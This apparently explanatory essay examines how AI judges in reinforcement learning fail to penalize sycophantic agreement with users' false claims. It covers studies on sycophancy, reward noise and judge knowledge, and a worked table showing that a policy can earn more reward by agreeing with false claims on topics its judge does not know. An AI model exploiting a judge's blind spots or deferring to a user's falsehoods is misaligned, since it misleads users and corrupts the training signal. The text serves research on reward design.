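# What an AI judge must know to penalize agreement with a user's false claim

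## Agreement, sycophancy and the fact a judge needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Predicting text well does not by itself make a model helpful or truthful, so developers train it further by scoring its answers to prompts and adjusting it to favor the kind of answer that scored well. People used to supply most of the scores, but a second AI model, called the judge, now often does.

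This arrangement gets awkward when a user has a fact wrong. An assistant that goes along with the mistake instead of correcting it deserves a lower score, but the judge needs some way to detect the mistake before it can penalize the assistant.

### How a score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the assistant. The assistant (also called the policy) usually writes several answers to a prompt. The judge reads the prompt and gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant's weights, the billions of internal values that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts. The algorithm has no measure of quality besides the reward, so if a false answer earns 8 and a true one earns 5, the assistant becomes more likely to give the false one.

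One common kind of judge is the preference model. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, crowdworkers compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a model learns from many such comparisons to score new answers. In some versions an AI makes comparisons too. Developers can also give a general-purpose language model a written rubric and use its grades directly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, this way, with rubrics that an AI had derived from values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with rubrics that stressed a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played it down. The researchers picked values that seemed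 likely to have this effect, so the result is evidence that it can happen but little evidence of how often it does.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in part in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, was that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

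### Sycophancy, and the part of it that concerns facts

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, but researchers do not agree on what the term covers. Sharma and colleagues use it for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, found it applied to agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that an answer with no factual errors can still be sycophantic if affirming the user has displaced independent judgment.

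Those broader senses matter for users, but they are a poor starting point for asking what a judge has to know, because nobody can look up whether a poem deserved its praise. Something outside the conversation does settle whether a factual claim is true. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) draws a similar line. It separates factual sycophancy, where the model gives up its correction of a verifiably incorrect claim, from opinion sycophancy, where the model drops a neutral stance and adopts the user's view.

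A false premise is a mistaken factual claim that the user states or assumes in a question. False-premise agreement is an answer that affirms a false premise or builds on it without correcting it, whatever the assistant's reason for agreeing.

### The same words, right and wrong

Suppose a user writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and asks whether there was an occasion for it. The assistant replies, "Yes, it opened for the world's fair that Paris held that year." This is false-premise agreement, because the tower opened in 1889, when Paris did hold a fair, and there was no fair there in 1899. If the user had written 1889, the same reply would be true. The reply and the user's tone are identical in both cases, so a judge has to know when the tower opened to tell the good answer from the bad one.

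Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a dataset on this principle. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and paired each with a false version, such as a man's true political party and one he never belonged to. A simulated user states one version to the assistant in one of ten styles, ranging from a hedged guess to a claim of authority. The assistant's replies to the two versions are byte-for-byte identical ("Yes, that's right." in the simplest format). The two conversations in a pair get opposite labels, determined only by whether the user's claim is true. Wu and Wei could consult Wikidata, but a judge that doesn't know the man's party and can't look it up would have to guess.

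Crossing the truth of the claim with what the assistant does about it gives four cases.

| | The assistant goes along | The assistant corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true (1889) | Good answer | Bad answer: the user had it right and now has it wrong |
| The claim is false (1899) | Bad answer: false-premise agreement | Good answer, if the correction is itself accurate |

The judge can usually tell from the answer whether it agrees with the user's claim. But a reference-free judge, which sees the prompt and the answer and no trusted source, has to rely on its own memory to decide whether the claim is true.

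A judge cannot simply penalize all agreement, because that would punish the assistant for confirming true claims. The grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues first determines whether the user's claim is valid, and it counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as an error. When the user's factual claim was valid, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points, both in crowdworker comparisons released by Anthropic and in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena. Some of the preference for agreement in these data is therefore justified. But the researchers warn that an assistant trained on data full of true claims can still learn that agreement is rewarded in general, even when the agreement in the data was rewarded for a good reason. Sharma and colleagues had already found that preference models sometimes score a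 persuasive confirmation of a misconception above a truthful answer.

Real answers can mix correction with agreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements taken from exam questions, in five languages, inside requests such as a student's plea for study resources. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers, but 29.4% of all answers mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and the affirming part tended to come first. In a study with 300 people, such ambiguity could leave readers' misconceptions in place. A judge may struggle to decide whether a mixed answer corrects the user at all. Closer reading can help with that, but it can't supply the date.

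### Claims inside questions

The user in the Eiffel Tower example stated the date outright, but could instead have asked, "Why did Paris wait until 1899 to open the Eiffel Tower?" The date would then be a presupposition, something the speaker treats as common ground without asserting it. Linguists test for a presupposition by checking whether it remains when a sentence is turned into a question or a denial. "Paris regretted the delay," "Did Paris regret the delay?" and "Paris did not regret the delay" all assume that there was a delay. Answering the question with a plain yes or no therefore leaves the assumption in place, and a listener who wants to reject it has to challenge the question itself.

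*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) uses the linguistic term "accommodation" for accepting an assumption built into what a speaker says without objecting to it. The researchers asked models in German about things politicians had supposedly done at rival parties' conferences. One question was whether a party resented the fact that its chairman had held a language course at another party's conference, though no such course took place. GPT-4o accommodated the false assumption in about 10% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 50% and Mistral 7B in 92%. Those models are old now, and the researchers chose falsehoods blatant enough that they expected any human listener to object.

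Newer models still go along more readily with a claim when it is part of a request. The models in *Pushback in a Haystack* generally objected less often in the study-resources setting than when the user asked whether the statement was true, though the gap varied considerably and was small for two Qwen models. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far a model's expressed belief moves with the user's. A score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far. In conversation, the current flagship models scored between roughly zero (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that relied on the claim, scores ranged from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Going along with an instruction's assumptions is often what the task requires, so Botas and colleagues kept only the tasks where an accurate answer clearly mattered.

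When a question presupposes a claim, the judge has to identify that claim before checking whether it is true. An assistant can explain the supposed ten-year delay with a story about construction trouble without saying "you're right" or affirming the date. *CREPE* (2022), a dataset of questions posted on Reddit, found false presuppositions in over a quarter of them, and it cites another count of 10% from the same kind of source. Some presuppositions, such as a supposed causal link between two facts, are hard to identify partly because they are subtle enough for the asker to deny having made them.

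### Claims that are neither true nor false for the judge's purposes

The four cases assume that somebody could settle the claim, but for some claims nobody can, at least for now. One proposition Botas and colleagues used is that daily social media use raises adolescents' anxiety and depression scores by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. When a claim is contested like this, with substantive evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, a good answer describes the state of the evidence instead of flatly agreeing or correcting the user. Other claims can't be checked. If a user mentions that her grandmother climbed the Eiffel Tower in its opening week, the assistant can take her word for it or leave it alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use separate labels for contested claims, personal experience that no outsider can verify, matters of faith or values, and empirical claims that lack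 adequate support.

A judge can easily confuse a claim that nobody can check with one that it cannot check itself. An obscure politician's party membership is recorded in a database, but to a judge that has no information about him, a claim about it looks much like the one about the grandmother's climb. If the judge treats every unfamiliar claim as leniently as an uncheckable one, it will also let through false claims about obscure but settled facts.

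### Deference and shared ignorance

Go back to the assistant that accepted 1899. Had the user asked for the opening date and offered none, the assistant might have answered 1889. In that case it had the fact available and dropped it because the user said otherwise. That is deference. Or it might have answered 1899 without any prompting, in which case the user's remark changed nothing. If the judge also takes 1899 to be the date, this is shared ignorance: agreement with a false claim that assistant and judge both believe. (If the assistant is wrong and the judge is not, the judge can catch the error in the ordinary way.)

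Researchers who study sycophancy mostly try to separate deference from ignorance. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognize the claim as false. They test for it only on questions that the model answers correctly when no one suggests an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) is stricter and keeps only questions that the model still gets right after the answer options swap places. Sharma and colleagues first checked that each assistant could identify who wrote 15 famous poems, then wrote 300 prompts that credited the poems to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name.

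Wu and Wei face the same problem, since a model that agrees with a false claim may not know it is false. They kept a fact only if a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, accepted the true version and rejected the false one, reasoning that larger models would know it too. This is a weak filter. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the pairs. And in the paper's example, where the false version puts an Indian politician in the Nazi party, a model could reject the claim from the name alone without knowing anything about the man.

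Knowing is also a matter of degree. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions, 50 or 100 times each, to see how much the answers varied. Separately, they suggested a wrong option after the model had chosen. On economics questions, the models switched to the suggestion 10.1% of the time on average when their sampled answers had all agreed, and 37.6% of the time when they had not. So a good part of what looks like caving in happens when the model was already unsure. But a model can also be consistently wrong. An assistant that wrongly answers 1899 all 100 times counts as certain, and a user who then says 1899 puts no pressure on it to change its answer.

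Deference in this sense also does not imply any particular motive. Shapira and colleagues told four recent models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the answers shifted toward the user's false claim by about the same amount in both conditions. Deference does not always lead to an error either, because an unsupported claim can happen to be true.

Each of these tests uses something that a judge reading only the answer lacks: a run without the user's claim, dozens of repeated samples, or an exam with a known key. An assistant can write "Yes, it opened for the world's fair that Paris held that year" when the user is right, when the user is wrong and the assistant knows it, or when both are wrong. To tell whether the claim is true, the judge needs a fact about the world. To tell deference from ignorance, it needs a fact about the assistant, which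 is what it would have said without the user's claim. Having one of these facts does not provide the other. Asking the assistant again without the user's date would expose deference, but an assistant that sincerely believes the date is 1899 will give the same answer both times. Training still requires a score, so the judge has to decide what to penalize without knowing which case it is in.

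## The argument that a judge cannot penalize an error it does not recognize

The Eiffel Tower example suggests a general argument about what any judge can penalize. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The score depends only on what the judge sees and what it knows.
2. Whether agreement deserves a penalty depends on whether the user's claim is false.
3. For some claims, nothing the judge sees or knows settles whether they are false.
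4. So for those claims, the score cannot track the truth.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If a judge's input and memory would be the same whether the tower opened in 1889 or 1899, it would give a response that agrees with the 1899 date the same score in both cases, and that score would be wrong in one of them.

Saying that a judge cannot penalize an error it does not recognize slightly overstates the argument. Such a judge might still penalize agreement with a false claim by luck, or because it marks down every confident claim on topics it knows little about. But it can't limit the penalty to agreement with false claims.

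### Do the premises hold?

A model computes its score from its input and its weights, so it is close to true by definition that the score depends only on what the judge sees and knows. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) therefore argue in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a judge can correctly give two situations different verdicts only if something it has access to differs between them, and that a more capable judge can't recover a distinction that its input lacks. They treat the judge's own world knowledge as a second, "partial and unreliable" source of information.

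In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost, although one gave a range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in all three runs. The same judge flagged the reply once it could read the passages.

Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges on claims drawn from documents. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The researchers caution that three similar scores don't establish a ceiling for judges without sources. Most of the numerical predictions they drew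 from their theory also failed, so their measurements support the argument better than their theory does. Claims about a particular document are also an unfavourable test of memory, because a judge is less likely to recall the document's details than a widely known fact such as when the Eiffel Tower opened.

"What the judge sees" also includes indirect clues to whether the user's claim is true. If users hedge more when they are wrong, a judge could use the hedging as a clue without knowing the fact. Wu and Wei's identical replies remove any such clue from the assistant's side, but ordinary conversations may contain many.

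When researchers grade this behaviour, the penalty depends on whether the user's claim is true. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) studies medical questions, each with a verified answer and a physician-validated false claim. When the false claim appears in the user's first message, the grader first checks whether the assistant's response is correct, and checks for agreement with the user only if it is incorrect. Agreeing for a bad reason may be a fault even when the user is right, but that is a reason to penalize deference rather than agreement with a false claim.

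The remaining premise, that some claims are beyond the judge, needs only a few examples to be true. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, provides a good example. A model can accept a client's account of a dispute and build competent legal advice on it. Without the court record, a grader can't tell whether the model tested the account or merely adopted it. Even a judge that remembered everything ever published wouldn't have the client's case file. Obscure public facts are different, because a better judge will know more of them. The argument's practical importance depends mostly on how many claims are beyond a given judge, and it includes no estimate of that number.

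The argument also assumes that a judge recognizes either every false claim or none, whereas real judges recognize some and miss others. A numerical example makes it easier to see what a partly informed judge rewards.

### A thousand prompts

A hypothetical judge sees 1,000 prompts, of which 100 contain a false claim and 900 a true one. It recognizes 60% of the false claims and takes the rest to be true. It also wrongly suspects 10% of the true claims. It gives an answer one point if the answer fits its view of the claim and no points otherwise.

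An assistant that agrees with 900 true claims and 100 false ones receives 150 penalties. Sixty are for agreeing with false claims, and the other 90 are for agreeing with true ones. The judge wrongly flags only 10% of the true claims, but this adds up because they outnumber the false ones nine to one. It also gives full marks to the remaining 40 agreements with false claims.

An assistant that confirmed every true claim and corrected every false one would earn 870 points, while one that always agreed would earn 850. The reward still favours accuracy, but by only 20 points, compared with 100 under an all-knowing judge.

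That average can hide a much lower recognition rate on unfamiliar topics. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) describe judges by the same two rates and warn that a single pair of rates lumps together cases of varying difficulty. Suppose the judge recognizes 95% of false claims on familiar topics and 25% on unfamiliar ones, and that half of the false claims fall in each group. The overall rate is still 60%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the judge suspects 10% of true claims on both kinds of topic.

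| What the assistant does | Points on 900 true claims | Points on 50 familiar false claims | Points on 50 unfamiliar false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 810 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 850 |
| Corrects every false claim | 810 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 870 |
| Corrects familiar false claims, agrees with unfamiliar ones | 810 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 895 |

The assistant with the highest total agrees with 50 false claims. It earns 25 points more than the accurate one, and it needs to know less, since it can agree with everything on the unfamiliar topics without knowing whether any of it is true. (An assistant that could predict the judge's verdict on every single claim would do better still, with all 1,000 points, and would "correct" 90 users who had been right.)

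To follow the split strategy, the assistant has to tell which topics are familiar to the judge and recognize false claims on those topics. There is some evidence that models can recognize a false claim and agree with it anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined twelve models and found that a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between words, carries a signal that a statement is wrong. The same heads carry this signal both when the model evaluates an isolated claim and when a user presses the model to agree. Disabling them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy, which went from 69% to 70%. These results don't show that a model can tell what its judge knows. But if the assistant and judge learned from similar text, the assistant's own uncertainty might be a fair guide to which topics the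 judge knows.

### The cost of penalizing on suspicion

A developer might respond by making the penalty harsher, so that a rejected agreement loses three points instead of earning nothing. On an unfamiliar false claim, agreeing would then average zero points (0.75 − 0.25 × 3) and correcting would still average 0.25, so the assistant would score higher by correcting. On a true claim, agreeing would average 0.6 points and correcting 0.1, so the assistant should still confirm what is true. The harsher penalty fixes the incentive, but even a perfectly accurate assistant would receive it for 90 correct agreements.

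The repair works because the judge suspects unfamiliar false claims more often (25%) than true ones (10%). If it suspected both at the same rate, agreeing would earn the same average score whether the claim was true or false, and so would correcting. Any penalty large enough to make correcting false claims score higher than agreeing with them would then do the same for "correcting" true ones. Such a judge could only move the assistant from agreeing too much to contradicting too much.

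Suspicion also does harm outside invented examples. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes tests in which a model revised its answers after reading a judge's complaints. In an instruction-following test where the judge could not see the instructions, the share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise, without any complaints, raised it to 87%. In a question-answering test, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source material, but the answers still got worse. These models were revising answers, not being trained on the scores, but the complaints did harm for the same reason a misplaced penalty would.

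*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested judges that decided which claims, from a stream of true and false ones, another model should learn. The two real judges were strict and tended to reject claims that conflicted with what they already held true. This kept out most falsehoods but also many truths. When claims backed by a source could bypass the judge, the number of updates learned more than doubled, while falsehoods fell from 21–23 per 1,000 learned claims to 5–9. A judge this strict would also penalize a good deal of agreement with true claims.

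### Random errors and consistent ones

The 60% recognition rate could describe two different judges. One judges each answer afresh and has a 60% chance of recognizing any given false claim. The other always recognizes the same 60 false claims and always takes the other 40 to be true. On average, both give the same number of penalties.

If the assistant writes eight answers to a prompt containing a false claim, four that correct the user and four that agree, the erratic judge accepts on average 2.4 of the corrections and 1.6 of the agreements. A single batch can easily favor agreement, but over many batches the small surplus of accepted corrections accumulates and corrections become more common. If the claim is one of the fixed judge's 40 misconceptions, that judge accepts all of the agreements and none of the corrections in every batch, so further training repeats the same mistake.

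Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when averaging helps. They use a quantity called Youden's J, the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. They analyse a common training algorithm, GRPO, which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. In their simplified model, the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

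−η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything in the formula except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows this down. If J is negative, they take over.

For the erratic judge, J on a false claim is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the assistant slowly learns to correct the user. On the unfamiliar topics, J is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The judge is wrong more often than right on these topics, so even purely random errors push the assistant toward agreement on average. Pooling all 1,000 prompts hides this problem, because the judge accepts 87% of good answers and 13% of bad ones overall, which gives a healthy-looking J of 0.74.

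The formula also implies that the rate of change is zero when *p* is 1. If the assistant never writes the correction because it too believes the tower opened in 1899, the judge has no correction to reward. So even a well-informed judge can't teach the assistant the date this way.

Experiments with artificial noise broadly agree with the theory. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with some of the rewards flipped, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also used programming tasks, the best reward was 0.892 with 5% errors of each kind, 0.869 with 30%, and 0.781 with 50%, where each score is random. Most of those settings were run only once. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions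 and one model still scored 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% without flips. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so not every model tolerates this much noise.

Lv and colleagues' result complicates the contrast between the two judges. They flipped the reward for whole questions, so every answer to those questions got the wrong score, as it would from a judge with a misconception. The damage was still small, presumably because the flipped questions had nothing in common that the model could learn, so the errors could cancel across questions even though they didn't cancel within one.

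A judge's misconceptions probably cluster on obscure topics and popular myths rather than occurring at random, and when the judge misses a false claim, it always rewards agreement. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that random flips are a poor stand-in for real errors for much the same reason. They trained a maths model with an answer key made entirely of wrong answers that the same model had produced earlier. Its accuracy was 8 to 10% below that of a model trained on a correct key, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for correct formatting. The model could earn reward by repeating mistakes it was already inclined to make, which Zhu and Kang call a confirmation bias loop.

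Training reinforces a wrong answer only if the assistant sometimes gives it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong labels that the model never produces, which waste training effort, from those it does produce, which training reinforces. Their maths problems have many wrong answers that the model never gives. But when a user states a false claim, the wrong answer is already in the prompt, so the assistant is likely to give it at least occasionally.

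The harm a consistent error does depends on what the assistant learns from it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct arithmetic and put the word in front, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed learning, because the model switched formats. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, a checker that accepted a narrower range of wrong answers, all on one side of the right one, did more damage than one that accepted a wider range.

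None of these experiments involved a user's false claim. The magic word also worked on every prompt, whereas agreeing with a false claim is rewarded only where the judge doesn't know the claim is false, so one would expect damage on certain topics rather than general collapse. If the assistant treats each claim separately, a misconception held by the judge acts like a wrong entry in an answer key. But if the assistant learns the broader rule of agreeing whenever a topic is obscure, that rule is more like the magic word.

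Adding judges doesn't reliably help, since they may share the misconception. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, people reviewed 100 randomly chosen verdicts on which two AI judges had agreed. They overturned 10 that had cleared the tutor of sycophancy. Those cases often involved mixed answers rather than missing facts, but they show that two judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

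### Three objections

Spotting an error may be easier than knowing the answer. A judge that doesn't know when the tower opened might still know that Paris held no world's fair in 1899, and so notice that the assistant's reply can't be right. If this is common, a judge can catch more false claims than its knowledge of the answers would suggest. Researchers could test this by picking facts that the judge gets wrong when asked directly, showing it true and false versions, and comparing how often it suspects each. The true versions are needed because a judge that suspected everything would also catch every false claim. Kumar and colleagues' judges scored near chance without sources, which is discouraging, though general knowledge may give a judge more to work with.

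Another objection is that the assistant will stay accurate even on claims where the score cannot detect errors. An assistant rewarded for correcting users on topics the judge knows may pick up a general habit of correcting them, and it may know facts that the judge doesn't. It would then behave like the accurate assistant in the table and never discover the extra 25 points. Testing this requires a set of true and false claims, divided by whether the judge knows them. Researchers would track the assistant's answers on both groups throughout training, using a trusted answer key that the judge never sees. A short run could be misleading. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on mislabelled problems first rose along with accuracy on the rest and later fell behind. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that some models kept improving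 despite wrong labels while others overfitted to them.

Finally, a judge may be able to detect deference without knowing the truth. If an assistant says 1889 and then switches to 1899 because the user insists, a judge might penalize the switch without knowing the correct date. A fair test would withhold the correct answer from the judge and check whether it can distinguish caving in from changing one's mind for a good reason. It would also have to show that the penalty reduces agreement with false claims the judge doesn't recognize. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) comes close, using judges that look for capitulation in a model's reasoning whether or not its final answer changed, but it also gives those judges the correct answer. A penalty for deference would still miss cases where neither the assistant nor the judge knows that the user's claim is false.

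## Does judging an answer require being able to give it?

An AI judge might recognize a correct answer it can't give, just as people often recognize a name they couldn't recall. It might give the wrong year when asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, yet recognize 1889 as correct when it reads it in an assistant's correction. A judge can also answer 1889 when asked but still accept 1899 when grading a fluent reply about the world's fair held the year the tower opened.

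A judge may be able to state a fact when asked, or it may only recognize the fact when it sees it. If judges often recognize facts they can't state, they can penalize agreement with more false claims than their own answers would suggest. But a judge may also know a fact and fail to use it when grading, and if this happens often, judges will penalize fewer.

Recognition can help only if at least one of the assistant's answers gives the correct year.

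### A preference model and 266 misconceptions

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested how the preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scores answers to users who are wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 proposed the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with the help of web searches. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment.

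The researchers had Claude 2 estimate how likely each misconception was to be true, then used the estimates to sort the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty. The easiest level holds the claims that Claude 2 rated least likely, such as that climate change is a hoax or that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest level holds the ones it rated most likely.

The preference model scored three kinds of reply. A bare correction, written by a person, told the user only that the claim was wrong. An explained correction also told the user why. The agreeing reply supported the misconception as convincingly as possible. To get it, the researchers had a model write 4,096 agreeing replies and kept the one that another preference model scored highest.

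The agreeing reply beat the correction without an explanation on 95% of the misconceptions. It usually lost to the explained correction, but won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Claude 2 and the preference model used to train it are different but closely related, so the misconceptions ranked hardest are roughly the ones the preference model is most likely to accept. On those, even a correction with reasons won only slightly more often than it lost. A preference model also gives the same text the same score every time, so these errors are consistent.

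Ignorance can't explain the 95%, though. The preference model scored the agreeing reply higher on all but about 13 misconceptions. Even if all 13 were in the easiest level, it would have preferred agreement on 21 of the 34 claims there, which are the ones Claude 2 was most confident were false. It probably had the knowledge to reject most of these but didn't use it, and gave more weight to a full, well-written reply than to a curt one.

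Sharma and colleagues also added a short exchange before the conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. With this exchange, the same preference model picked more truthful replies. The exchange contained no facts about the misconceptions, so the model may have made better use of information it had already learned. But all 266 claims were false, so it may just have favoured corrections more in general.

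In a further experiment, the preference model picked the reply it scored highest from a much larger pool. An early version of Claude, instructed to be sycophantic, wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the preference model's picks were sycophantic. An ideal selector that always preferred a truthful reply still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some pools contained no truthful reply. So a truthful reply was available for roughly three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, and the preference model picked one for only about a third of those.

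Both experiments were deliberately hard. The agreeing replies in the first had already been selected for their appeal, and the pools of replies in the second came from a model meant to agree. An ordinary assistant's agreement would be less polished, at least until training against such a judge made it more so. Selection by the preference model did make replies more truthful overall, but much less than ideal selection did.

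People had similar trouble. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each agreeing reply with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. None of them was the user in the conversation, so a wish to be flattered can't explain their mistakes. Some presumably believed the misconception or found the argument for it convincing. The preference model was trained partly on human comparisons and may have learned some of its errors from them.

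Claude 2 is several generations old, and a current model would presumably reject many of the claims it found plausible, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges. Sharma and colleagues also called the dataset a proof of concept and warned that a few of the misconceptions might be true.

### Grading questions the judge got wrong

Sharma and colleagues had to infer the judge's beliefs from a related model. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used a more direct method in *No Free Labels* and had the judge answer the questions itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, including one on how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test, MT-Bench. They first corrected its reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, because 15 of the 40 were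 wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers left out the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew for every question whether the judge's own answer had been right.

They measured how well each judge agreed with the human experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

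κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If right and wrong answers are equally common, a judge that agrees with the experts 65% of the time has a kappa of 0.30. These are the results when the judge graded one answer at a time:

| Judge | No reference, judge's own answer right | No reference, judge's own answer wrong | With reference, judge's own answer right | With reference, judge's own answer wrong |
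|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with the experts far less on questions the judges had answered wrongly than on questions they had answered correctly. The fifth, Yi, did poorly on both groups. The pattern is clear even though the margins of error are wide, about ±0.14 for GPT-4o's 0.16.

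On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, its agreement with the human markers rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it saw the expert's reference answer. The questions and the answers it graded had not changed, so its agreement had been low because it lacked the correct answer, not because those questions were harder to grade. Some of the rise was to be expected, because the human markers had graded by the same references, as instructed. That matters only where a reference is wrong, though, and the professionals had checked the references carefully.

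Whether a model answered a question correctly is also a rough measure of its knowledge. Each model made only one attempt at each question, and the markers failed an answer if any part of it was wrong. A judge that knew the accounting rule but made an arithmetic mistake would be put in the "wrong" group. This probably makes the difference between the groups look smaller than a more precise test would show.

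In another version of the task, which came close to testing recognition, Krumdick and colleagues showed the judge a right answer and a wrong one side by side and asked it to pick the right one. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. On the questions each of the other judges had missed, kappa was 0.39 for Llama, 0.21 for Qwen, 0.13 for Yi and slightly below zero for Phi 4. Some judges recognized some right answers that they had failed to give, but not many. Even these scores may overstate recognition, because the two answers came from different models and often differed greatly in general quality.

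Most of these questions take several steps to answer. A correct date might be easier to recognize than the correct treatment of a lease, so a false claim about a date might be easier to catch than these results suggest.

A small judge with the right answer could do better than a large one without it. Grading single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B had an overall kappa of 0.63 when it saw the experts' references. GPT-4o had 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with references it had written itself. When the judges chose between two answers, most of this advantage disappeared. Qwen with expert references scored 0.85 on another measure of accuracy, called F1, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o alone and 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own references. (On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its own references made it worse at choosing, with kappa falling from 0.30 to 0.16.)

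The researchers also gave judges references that people had edited to include errors. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with the experts across the five judges fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. In a few cases a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference, but mostly the false text made the judgments worse. A user's false claim is also text in the judge's prompt. It should carry less authority than a labelled reference answer, so its effect is probably smaller, but it may still sway a judge that knows the right answer.

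### Knowing the answer and accepting a wrong one

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a model's ability to judge answers is largely independent of its ability to give them. Eleven models answered questions from 21 tasks and then graded answers from three other, mostly weaker models. The largest set of questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each.

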